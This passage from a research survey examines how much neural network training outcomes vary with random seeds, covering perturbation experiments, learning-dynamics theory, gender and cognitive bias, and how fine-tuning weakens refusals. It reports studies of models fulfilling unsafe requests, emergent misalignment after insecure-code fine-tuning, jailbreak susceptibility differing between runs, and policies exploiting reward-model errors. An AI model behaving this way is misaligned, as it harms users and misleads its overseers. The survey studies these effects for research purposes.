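The copies share everything else, so any difference at the end comes from that one change. Kwok and colleagues measured the distance between the two sets of weights, the loss barrier on the straight line between them, the same barrier after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, and the similarity of the activations near the end of the network. They reordered the neurons because neurons in a layer are interchangeable, so two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order.

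The main experiments used an image classifier with about a million weights, trained for 20,000 to 25,000 steps. At step 0, a change 0.01% as large as the starting weights produced a large barrier. So did changing one weight by less than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. The same change had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. By the halfway point, only changes 10% as large as the starting weights produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, and pairs with higher barriers also had less similar activations, so the copies had probably learned different computations.

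The training settings affected this sensitivity. A longer learning-rate warm-up and a wider, shallower network both reduced it, but even together they did not remove it at step 0. Adam, the type of update rule that most language models use, increased it. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree about whether larger batches help.)

None of these from-scratch runs trained a language model, but Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned two, MultiBERT and the one-billion-weight OLMo-1B, from checkpoints at several stages of pretraining. Earlier and larger changes again produced higher barriers, but longer pretraining didn't reliably make fine-tuning more stable. On two of the five MultiBERT tasks, the final checkpoint gave the highest barriers, and more pretraining could also make fine-tuning OLMo less stable. Each of these results is an average of only two runs.

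The three mislabeled Pythia runs that Tang and colleagues identified are an accidental version of the experiment in pretraining, because they repeat the original run with slight disturbances. Measuring how far they drift from the original would test whether language models are as sensitive to such disturbances as image classifiers are.

### Early and late randomness

An older experiment seems to contradict the finding that sensitivity fades quickly. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained image classifiers identically for a number of passes through the data before letting them differ at random. Models that began to differ after 50 of 500 passes varied nearly as much in final accuracy as models that differed from the start.

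The two experiments probably measure different things. Kwok and colleagues make one small change and then keep everything else identical, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end, which adds a new disturbance at every step. The outcomes also differ, since two models with no barrier between them can still disagree on individual images, as Kwok and colleagues point out. Early randomness therefore seems to affect which region of weight space a run ends up in, and later randomness still changes individual answers within that region.

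Early steps can determine which region the weights end up in without contributing most of the movement towards their final values. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* estimated how far a typical training example moves the weights towards those values. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, this distance peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000.

### Starting weights, data order or hardware?

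Summers and Dinneen also compared the sources of randomness, with 100 runs for each, in an image classifier and a small recurrent language model, which reads one word at a time. The smallest change they tried altered the last binary digit of one weight, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

| What differs between runs | Image classifier: standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Image classifier: share of answers on which two runs disagree | Language model: standard deviation of perplexity | Language model: share of predictions on which two runs disagree |
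|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 0.20 | 17.3% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | – | – |
| Hardware rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% | – | – |
| Dropout and similar random operations | – | – | 0.19 | 17.3% |
| All sources at once | 0.26 | 10.7% | 0.18 | 17.4% |
| Last digit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% | 0.19 | 17.7% |

In one pair of image classifiers that initially differed by a single digit, accuracy was 0.2 percentage points apart after the first pass through the data and 10 points apart after the third. They finished at 90.0% and 90.1%, but pairs like this one classify about a tenth of the images differently.

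Summers and Dinneen conclude that the sources of randomness look equally important because any change to the weights, however small, sets off the same amplification. The amplification requires at least one hidden layer. In a linear model, which has none, changing one digit did not change any predictions.

The equality holds only for long training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the comparison with 4,000 runs per setting. After one pass through the images, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.33 points when all the sources varied, and the variance (its square) was 25% to 40% lower when only one did. After 64 passes, the standard deviation was 0.158 points with only the starting weights varying and 0.160 with everything varying. The change came between 16 and 32 passes, or roughly 1,600 to 3,200 steps.

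A Pythia run has 143,000 steps, which suggests that language model pretraining is well past the point where one source of randomness is enough. But the image classifiers went through the same data many times, while a language model usually sees most of its text once, so step counts may not be comparable.

Few pretraining experiments vary only the starting weights or only the data order, but the results mostly agree with this picture. In the 300-million-weight models of *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varying either one alone produced most of the spread in loss and most of the gain from pooling the runs' predictions. Data order contributed slightly more than starting weights to this gain, which measures how much the runs disagree. These models trained on only 200 million tokens. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared DataDecide models by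 their results on one set of test prompts. Pairs of runs that shared only the starting weights or only the data order were no more alike than pairs that shared neither. The average correlation was 0.822 in each of the first two cases and 0.823 in the third.

Tang and colleagues found one way in which shared starting weights do matter. They varied what the "teacher" model, which writes the number sequences, had in common with the "student" that trains on them. Then they counted the students that came to favor the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did:

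| Teacher and student (160-million-weight Pythia models) | Share of students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Two Pythia runs with the same starting weights evidently remain compatible in some way after 143,000 steps, even though they saw the text in a different order. This compatibility doesn't show up in test scores. It also isn't universal, since among DataDecide models, students that shared only the teacher's starting weights did no better than students that shared neither weights nor training text (37% in both cases). Comparisons between conditions are rough because the test was designed to detect whether any transfer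 occurs.

### Combining starting weights with data orders

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can test every combination of several sets of starting weights and several data orders. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a large BERT model 2,100 times in total across four tasks. For three of the tasks, they paired each of 25 sets of starting weights with each of 25 data orders, and for the fourth they used 15 of each. Only the output layer's 2,048 weights, out of the model's 340 million, started at random values.

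| Task | Training examples | Standard deviation of score, all runs | Among runs with the same starting weights | Among runs with the same data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Does one sentence imply the other? | 2,500 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,600 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| Is the review positive? | 67,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

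Fixing only the starting weights or only the data order barely reduces the spread. On the first task, fixing the weights removes about 10% of the variance and fixing the order removes about 6%. The rest depends on the particular combination of weights and order, or on other randomness such as dropout.

Dodge and colleagues nevertheless argue that some seeds are better than others. One set of starting weights ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. They also found a statistically significant difference between the best and worst seeds on every task, for both starting weights and data order. But picking the best and worst of 25 seeds after seeing the results guarantees a sizeable gap. There are 300 possible pairs among 25 seeds and 105 among 15. After a standard correction for that many comparisons, only two of the eight differences remain significant, one for starting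 weights on the first task and one for data order on the last.

Much of the spread on the three smaller tasks came from failed runs, which did no better than always giving the most common answer. The seeds with the worst averages were mostly those whose runs failed more often.

Jordan's results show that the importance of the seed depends on the model. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the first task in the table. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 points for the base model and 2.24 for the large one. Some of that spread reflects real differences in quality, and some is luck with the particular test questions. To separate them, Jordan calculates the variance that independent errors would produce and subtracts it:

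real variance ≈ variance of test error − (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where n is the number of questions and pᵢ is the share of runs that get question i wrong. If a run's error on one question gives no information about its errors on the others, the two terms are equal and the runs are equally good. The estimated standard deviation of real quality was 0.21 points for the base model and 2.08 for the large one. Real differences therefore account for about 7% of the variance in the base model and 86% in the large one.

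Training several runs and keeping the best helps little with the base model, where the top 15% of runs on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 points on another set. With the large model, choosing the best run helps, perhaps mainly because it avoids the failed runs.

Jordan also found that runs that perform equally well on familiar inputs can differ on unfamiliar ones. Among 1,000 image classifiers, the real standard deviation was 0.03 points on ordinary photographs and 0.18 to 0.26 on three sets of unusual images, including sketches. Similarly, the BERT models scored alike on ordinary sentence pairs but very differently on HANS.

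### Why strong patterns come first

Runs learn many things in the same order, which is surprising given how sensitive training is. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves a simplified case that helps explain this. The network has input, hidden and output layers, and each layer only multiplies and adds. The training data contain several patterns, each of which links an input feature to an output feature and has a strength s.

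Under certain starting conditions, the network learns each pattern separately. Let a be the weight that carries the pattern into the hidden layer and b the weight that carries it out. The product u = ab measures how much of the pattern the network has learned, and learning is complete when u = s. Gradient descent, the simplest training rule, changes the two weights at these rates:

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

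Each weight's growth depends on the size of the other, so when both start small, both grow slowly. If a and b start equal, the product follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

At first u is tiny and grows exponentially, which looks like a plateau because a multiple of almost nothing is still almost nothing. Then it rises quickly and levels off at s. The time at which the network has learned half the pattern is

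t = (1/2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1) ≈ (1/2s) × ln(s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value of u, which depends on the random starting weights, and time is in units of one over the learning rate. The strength s divides the whole expression, but u₀ enters only through a logarithm. Doubling the strength nearly halves the time, whereas a tenfold change in u₀ shifts it by only 1.15/s.

Suppose that chance puts u₀ anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.001:

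| Strength s | Half-learned at, if u₀ = 0.001 | Half-learned at, if u₀ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 2.48 |
| 1.8 | 2.08 | 2.72 |

Every run learns the pattern with strength 4 first, because even its slowest learning time is well ahead of the others' fastest. The order of the other two depends on chance. If the pattern with strength 2 starts at 0.0001 and the one with strength 1.8 starts at 0.001, the weaker pattern is learned first of the two. When each starting value is drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale across the range, the weaker pattern is learned before the stronger one in about 21% of runs. A pattern must have a strength of about 2.7 to always be learned before a pattern of strength 2.

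The formula also predicts that near ties become rarer when the starting weights are smaller, because the wait is longer and the stronger pattern has more time to pull ahead. With both limits a million times lower, the pattern with strength 1.8 almost never comes first.

### How far this carries to transformers

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with a simulated network of the same shape but with a nonlinear step. They found similar learning curves but warn that this probably depends on the problem.

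Language models show some of the predicted effects. Chang and colleagues found that their GPT-2 runs learned frequent tokens sooner and agreed more on them, and Fehlauer and colleagues also found more agreement on frequent tokens. The formula predicts both results if frequent tokens count as strong patterns, because chance affects timing less as s grows. But almost any theory would predict them, because frequent tokens take part in more updates.

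The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs, a squared-error loss, patterns that don't interfere with one another, and plain gradient descent. Several of these assumptions fail in a transformer. Adam, unlike plain gradient descent, divides each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients, so small gradients need not mean slow growth. Nobody has a simple way to measure the strength of a pattern such as "continue a repeated string" in a collection of text. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why some patterns are learned in a fixed order than for predicting when each one appears.

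A larger limitation of the simplified network is that every run, given enough training, learns the same function, even if runs learn the patterns in a different order. Saxe and colleagues point to an earlier proof that such networks have no poor solutions in which training can get stuck. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes these networks as a manageable model of how depth affects learning, though one that can represent only linear relationships. They can explain why the onset of an ability varies between runs, but not why one run never gains the ability or why two runs learn different rules.

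The order in which patterns develop in a transformer may affect the final model. A run that finds one adequate solution first has less remaining loss to push it towards another, which would explain how a small early advantage could decide between competing circuits like those of Musat and colleagues. Training may also end before a late pattern develops.

### Why wider networks are luckier

Some tasks give a network almost no partial progress to build on. In the parity task of Baherwani and colleagues, for example, knowing only some of the positions doesn't help. Each position on its own has a strength of zero in the formula, so the predicted wait is infinite. The starting weights can matter much more in tasks like this.

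Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied a network with one hidden layer that must find which k of n input bits determine the answer. They describe four resources that can substitute for one another: more data, a larger network, more training steps and luck. For the hardest choice of the k bits, and ignoring logarithmic factors, their theorem implies a limit of roughly

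chance of success ≤ 2 × r × T × m / (number of possible sets of k bits)

where r is the number of weights, T the number of training steps and m the number of examples. Doubling any of the three doubles the limit. On small problems the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out, so it matters only when the number of possible sets is enormous.

The argument for width is easiest to see when each hidden neuron starts out connected to only a few inputs. Suppose that 3 of 50 bits matter, and each neuron starts with connections to 10 bits chosen at random. The chance that a given neuron is connected to all three relevant bits is

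(10 × 9 × 8) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.6%

Such a neuron has a much easier search, with 120 possible sets of three instead of 19,600. A network needs only one or a few of these lucky neurons, and the chance of having at least one rises with the number of neurons:

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Chance of at least one lucky neuron |
|---|---|
| 25 | 14% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 500 | 95% |

A wider layer gives the network more random starting points, some of which need fewer examples to learn the task, but it does not make any individual neuron better. Edelman and colleagues tested this with 50 runs for each combination of width and amount of data. The share of successful runs rose with both, and a wider network could make up for a smaller data set. Narrow networks with little data failed under nearly every seed, while at intermediate settings the outcome depended on the seed.

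The argument would explain why more of the larger models succeed in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues and among the Pythia runs. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head in a transformer could act like a hidden neuron. But Edelman and colleagues tested only small networks without attention, and heads in a trained transformer aren't independent attempts, because they use one another's output. Extra layers also prevented any learning in one of the parity experiments, so only some ways of increasing size give a network more chances to succeed.

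If success depends on lucky starting weights, the same weights should tend to succeed again with a different data order. In pretraining, Yang and Park's 278 models did not show this tendency. Either lucky starting weights matter only in tasks like parity, or training amplifies the differences between data orders so much that the benefit of a good start is soon lost.

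## Do bias, refusal and other safety-related behaviours vary between runs?

Runs of the same recipe usually show a bias or other safety-related behaviour in the same direction, but its strength can vary several-fold. For a few behaviours, even the direction depends on the seed. Ordinary test scores barely differ between these runs, so they don't reveal the variation. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that repeat only fine-tuning. The few that also repeat pretraining suggest that the pretraining seed often matters more.

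### Gender bias in 25 pretraining runs

Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in the MultiBERTs to demonstrate the Multi-Bootstrap, their method for combining uncertainty about runs and test questions. They trained a small classifier on top of each pretrained model to decide whom a pronoun refers to, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The test sentences cover 60 occupations, with male, female and neutral pronouns. For each occupation, they measured how much more readily the classifier links it to one gender than to the other. The bias score is the correlation between these 60 numbers and the real gender balance of the occupations in US labor statistics. A score of 0 means the two are unrelated, and a score of 1 means the classifier follows the real imbalance exactly.

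The classifiers' accuracy hardly depended on the pretraining seed (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but their bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have reported almost no bias or strong bias, depending on the seed.

Some of that range comes from random choices in training the classifier. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained five classifiers per pretraining run and averaged their scores. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 across the 25 runs. When they instead averaged five scores drawn at random from all the runs, the standard deviation was only 0.05, so most of the variation comes from pretraining. They then trained 25 new classifiers on each of five pretraining runs. Four of the runs had fairly similar scores, but the fifth scored 0.57, against 0.37 for the run they compared it with (p = 0.009). They seem to have chosen this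 pair from the ten possible pairs after seeing the results, so the difference is less certain than the p-value suggests.

Variation between runs also affects tests of ways to reduce bias. The team pretrained each model for another 50,000 steps on text with male and female pronouns swapped in randomly chosen sentences. This lowered the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001), and most runs improved. But the treated models still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the untreated ones. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.11, a treated model would look more biased than an untreated model from a different pretraining run about 15% of the time.

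### When a preference for male words appears

Van der Wal and colleagues used three tests to track how the PolyPythias models handle gender during training. The first checks grammar, for example whether the model gives "Mary hurt herself" a higher probability than "Mary hurt himself". The second pairs a stereotyped sentence with a non-stereotyped one and counts how often the model gives the stereotyped one the higher probability. The third measures whether words like "man" or words like "woman" are more probable in simple template sentences.

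Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models start to learn the grammar and suddenly develop a strong preference for male words. Stereotyping also rises around then, but less sharply. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia runs learn how common each word is and begin to use context during the same period. The male preference may therefore begin as an effect of word frequency, if the training text contains more male words than female ones, but that is a guess.

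The bias scores vary a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from unreliable tests, with too few or badly written items, rather than real differences in bias. That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. All ten runs of each model size are tested on the same items, so a gap between two runs is a real difference in how they treat those sentences. But a small test isn't enough to tell whether the gap would persist on other sentences about gender. The MultiBERTs results suggest that it sometimes would, because one run stood out even when Sellam and colleagues resampled the 60 occupations.

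A simple check would be to split each test in half and see whether runs that score high on one half also score high on the other. If they do, the runs differ in bias; otherwise, van der Wal and colleagues are right. Timing could also explain some of the early variation, because runs that start the same steep rise at slightly different steps will briefly have very different scores.

### Cognitive biases after fine-tuning

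People often prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested language models for 32 such cognitive biases. They gave each model a neutral version of a question and a version designed to induce the bias, and converted the difference between the answers into a score from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model showed the usual human bias, and a negative score means it showed the reverse.

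Researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds for each combination. On average, bias scores varied only slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU exam questions, but some biases changed direction. The table shows four of the least stable biases and one that was fairly stable.

| Bias | Model and instructions | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
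|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring the current state of affairs | OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| Giving more weight to bad news | OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| Overvaluing what one owns | T5, Flan | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| Favoring one's own group | T5, Flan | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| Seeing past events as predictable | OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| MMLU accuracy, for comparison | OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

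To find out where the biases come from, Itzhak and colleagues measured the distances between the models' sets of 32 scores. Models that shared a pretrained model were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for those that didn't. Sharing the instructions made less difference (1.24 against 1.28). Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, trained by other groups, showed the same pattern. The team concludes that biases come mainly from pretraining.

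The comparison supports the weaker claim that the pretrained model matters more than the instructions. Models that shared a pretrained model were still about 89% as far apart as models that didn't, so most of the variation comes from something else. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and training text, so the result doesn't show what effect a new pretraining seed would have.

Itzhak and colleagues also argue that the fine-tuning seed changes how a bias shows up but not the underlying tendency. This is partly an assumption of their experimental design. As evidence, they compared the average of their three seeds with the developers' fine-tuned models and found correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations explain only a quarter to a third of the variance, although some of the mismatch may come from their less compute-intensive fine-tuning method.

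### Harmful answers after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless material can weaken its safety training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured how much this effect depends on the seed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned a one-billion-weight Llama model and a seven-billion-weight Mistral model on two general question-and-answer datasets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

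Fine-tuning raised the average score substantially in every setting, but the amount depended on the seed. Of the many settings, the widest gap was among five identically configured Llama models, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82. Part of that gap seems to come from the models choosing their words partly at random when they answered. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave different scores.

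Results on the cause of the damage were more consistent across seeds. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose far less than with the human-written answers. This suggests that the new content, rather than the fine-tuning process, causes most of the harm.

Fraser and colleagues did not vary the pretraining seed, but *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* did, in a set of 150 safety-trained models. Refusal patterns correlated at 0.98 between copies of the same pretraining run, 0.81 across pretraining seeds and 0.78 across data recipes.

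### Emergent misalignment

Some models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, start to behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested for it in 12 open models, 11 of them with two fine-tuning seeds. It measured the effect as the alignment score after training on secure code minus the score after training on insecure code, so a positive number means the insecure code made the model less aligned.

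The effect was statistically significant under both seeds in two models, under one seed in three models, and under neither in six, by the paper's classification. Results for six of the models show what lies behind these labels:

| Model | First seed | Second seed | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
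| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | No effect |

The three "inconsistent" models moved in the same direction under both seeds, but only one of each model's two results passed the significance threshold. For Llama-3.1-70B, the first seed's result missed it by 0.001. The two seeds' results differ more in the size of the effect, which varies by a factor of two or three, than in whether it exists. The variation is more striking for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose two seeds gave effects in opposite directions. The "no effect" label is also weak evidence about a model, because even if 78% of its fine-tuning runs became misaligned, two runs would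 both miss the effect 5% of the time.

Some of the measured variation between runs comes from testing models on too few questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a better alignment score and a lower training loss, which would hint at a safer solution to the same task. The largest such gap shrank as they tested the models on more questions, so much of the apparent difference between runs was probably noise. The runs differed in schedule, not seed, but a short test would exaggerate differences between seeds in the same way.

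Even a longer test may not show how runs differ. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of bad behavior in eight models fine-tuned on 13 data sets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that the rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment is also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. To measure the effect of the seed, researchers therefore need to keep the data, questions and judge identical.

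### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Developers often train a chatbot with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores answers as people would. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. If r is the reward, then

P(person prefers the second answer) = σ(r(second) − r(first))

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Only differences in reward matter here, so two reward models could give every answer to a question different scores and still agree on every preference. To make the scores comparable, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty that keeps rewards near zero.

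In one study, researchers pretrained T5 models at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, using five seeds per size. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: summarizing posts, answering helpfully and keeping summaries factual. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task. On unseen data of the same kind as the training data, the 25 models in each set did almost equally well, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points.

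The differences appeared when the reward models were used to choose answers. A language model wrote several answers to each question, and the one that a reward model scored highest was selected. Other reward models from the same pretraining run rated the selected answer nearly as highly as expected from their shared training, while those from other pretraining runs rated it significantly lower. On both summaries and helpfulness, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time, and using larger models did not eliminate this disagreement. Training a language model against one reward model made the disagreement worse, because the language model shifted towards answers that this reward model overrated.

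This is underspecification. The training data leave the scores for unusual answers undetermined, just as they left open which rules BERT models learned for judging sentence pairs. Combining five reward models helped, and five from different pretraining runs helped more than five fine-tunings of one run. But averaging over seeds can remove only errors that vary between runs, and the recipe produced some errors in every reward model. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts.

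### What one tested model can support

Testing one model trained by a new method gives little evidence about how often the method produces deception. If the model deceives users, that shows the method can produce deception, but by the usual 95% standard the true share of deceptive runs could be as low as 5%. If the model is honest, the share could still be as high as 95%.

The size of an effect can also vary between seeds. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training a model in a particular response style increased its rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points under three seeds. Only the first increase was clearly different from zero. Using only that seed would have given a significant effect about twice as large as the other two runs showed. The paper reports the range rather than treating any single run's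 value as the effect.

Repeating only the fine-tuning is cheaper, but it leaves out the pretraining seed. If a researcher fine-tunes each of P pretrained models F times, the variance of the average result is

variance = σ²(pretraining)/P + σ²(fine-tuning)/(P × F)

Suppose differences between pretraining runs and differences between fine-tuning runs each contribute a variance of σ². The average result then has a variance of 1.04σ² when one pretrained model is fine-tuned 25 times, and 0.24σ² when five pretrained models are fine-tuned five times each. Both designs use 25 fine-tuning runs, but the second gives a much better estimate of what the method does in general. Few researchers can pretrain five models, but the public suites let them test a fine-tuning method on several pretraining runs of a small model.

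Variation between seeds doesn't matter to a company deciding whether to release one particular model, because the company needs to know how that model behaves. It does matter if the company retrains the model and relies on the old safety results, or if others cite those results as evidence about the training method.

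## If every run learns the same thing, is the training objective the cause?

Repeated runs of a recipe that all learn the same thing don't by themselves show that the training objective, the quantity that training reduces, makes that outcome inevitable. Runs that differ only in their seed also share the training text, the architecture, the learning-rate schedule and the tokenizer, which is the program that splits text into tokens. Their agreement shows that chance makes little difference, but any of the shared factors could be the reason they agree.

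Disagreement between runs supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. If some runs of a recipe learn one rule and others learn another, the recipe doesn't determine which one a model learns, at least at that model size and length of training. The objective may still make one rule more likely than the other.

To find the cause of an agreement, researchers have to change one of the shared factors and see whether the outcome changes too.

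| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Have the model predict hidden words from both sides instead of the next word, using the same text | The outcome appears under one objective only |
| Statistics of the text | Train the same model on different text, or on text that lacks a certain pattern | The outcome follows the text |
| Architecture | Train a different kind of network on the same text in the same order | The outcome appears in one kind of network only |
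| Schedule | Change the warm-up, the batch size or the length of the run | The event moves when the schedule does |
| Tokenizer | Split the same text differently | The outcome depends on the split |
| The test itself | Score the same runs with other questions or another threshold | The agreement disappears |

Many of the comparisons below change several factors at once, because the researchers used models that others had trained. Such a comparison is informative mainly when the outcome stays the same, because then none of the changes matters much. If the outcome differs, nobody can tell which factor was responsible.

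### The order of grammar learning

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tested whether different models learn English grammar in the same order. They used the BLiMP sentence pairs, which cover 67 points of grammar with 1,000 pairs each. At any checkpoint, a model has 67 accuracy scores, one for each point. The correlation between two models' scores shows whether they do well and badly on the same points.

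Four small GPT-2 models with different seeds had very similar lists from about step 10,000. Because a larger GPT-2 learns faster, it was compared with the small ones at equal perplexity instead of equal steps, and the correlation was above 0.9. The models also gave largely the same answers to individual pairs (κ = 0.83). Training on film subtitles, news or web pages changed the list more than a new seed did, but this difference shrank during training. Finished models from other groups, including an LSTM, had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 with the small GPT-2.

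The correlation usually peaked when the two models had about the same average accuracy. Choshen and colleagues therefore describe learning as approximately one-dimensional, meaning that a model's average accuracy alone predicts fairly well which points of grammar it has mastered.

This pattern did not extend to 5-gram models, which predict a word by counting what followed the previous four words in the training text. Their lists could differ from a GPT-2's even when the average accuracy was the same. One 5-gram model used the same text as the GPT-2 models and also predicted the next word. So the text and the task don't fully explain the shared order, and something about neural networks, or about training them in small steps, must contribute.

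Part of the agreement also comes from the test, because the order in which models master BLiMP's 67 grammar points partly depends on how well simple word statistics work on each one. A model that uses only word frequency scores 100% on seven of the points and 0% on eight. On some points, the GPT-2 models start well and then get worse. For example, one point can be solved by always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself", and the models lose this crude preference as they learn to use more context.

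*Language acquisition* (Evanson, 2023) also reports that models learn skills in a systematic order, based on 48 GPT-2 models and 96 tests. The skills that the models mastered last were already improving in the first training steps, so the order reflects how quickly the models learned each skill. Only some of the stages matched those of 54 children aged 18 months to six years, which suggests that the order isn't simply a property of English.

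### Does it have to be next-word prediction?

Michaelov and colleagues come closest to attributing what runs learn in common to the training objective. Their Parc suite gives the cleanest comparison of architectures because its transformers, Mamba networks and RWKV networks share a data order. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities of the test words correlated at 0.93 or higher between any two of these models, whether or not their architectures matched.

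They then tried to predict these log-probabilities from three simple quantities, across more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights:

log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ × log(word frequency) + b₂ × log(5-gram probability) + b₃ × similarity to context

The last term measures how close the word is in meaning to the words before it. The formula fits best early in training, when predictions depend most on word frequency, and at that point it explains 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then falls but stays above 50% even for the largest models.

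Every model went through the same phases, from word frequencies to longer sequences, but the timing varied. Larger Pythia models usually entered the phases sooner than smaller ones, while the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes entered them later.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the next-word task itself may be the largest factor, and perhaps the decisive one. But all their models were trained on that task, so they could only infer its role by ruling out other factors, and the models also shared English text and gradient-based updates. Their test of different training data is also weaker than it looks, because the two text collections probably have very similar statistics. Word counts from one collection predicted the models trained on the other almost equally well.

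An earlier study did vary the task. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen trained four models on the same books and Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 and an LSTM predicted the next word, while BERT and a bidirectional LSTM predicted a word from the text on both sides. For 611 words from a checklist of children's early vocabulary, they found the training step at which each model had gone halfway from chance to its best prediction of the word.

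All four models went through similar phases, though they matched the statistics of word pairs only loosely. Word frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variance in when a model learned a word, compared with about 1% in children. Children can also learn from other sources, such as seeing the objects that words refer to.

The similar phases under both tasks point to the statistics of the text as a cause. Suppose a model can't yet use context, so it gives each word w the same probability q(w) everywhere. If p(w) is the word's real frequency, the average loss is

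loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

which is smallest when q(w) = p(w). This is true whether the model has to guess a hidden word or the next one. A model that can use only one neighboring word does best by matching word pairs. The formula gives the best prediction at each stage, but it doesn't explain why simpler stages come first. That seems to depend on how gradient descent works, as in the simplified networks of Saxe and colleagues, which learn strong patterns before weak ones.

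The objective still affected some details. The two next-word models learned nouns and function words later than verbs and adjectives, but word class made no significant difference in the other two models. The evidence is limited because Chang and Bergen trained only one model of each kind, and their two tasks are closely related, as both reward a high probability for the word that occurred.

### The order of skills across model families

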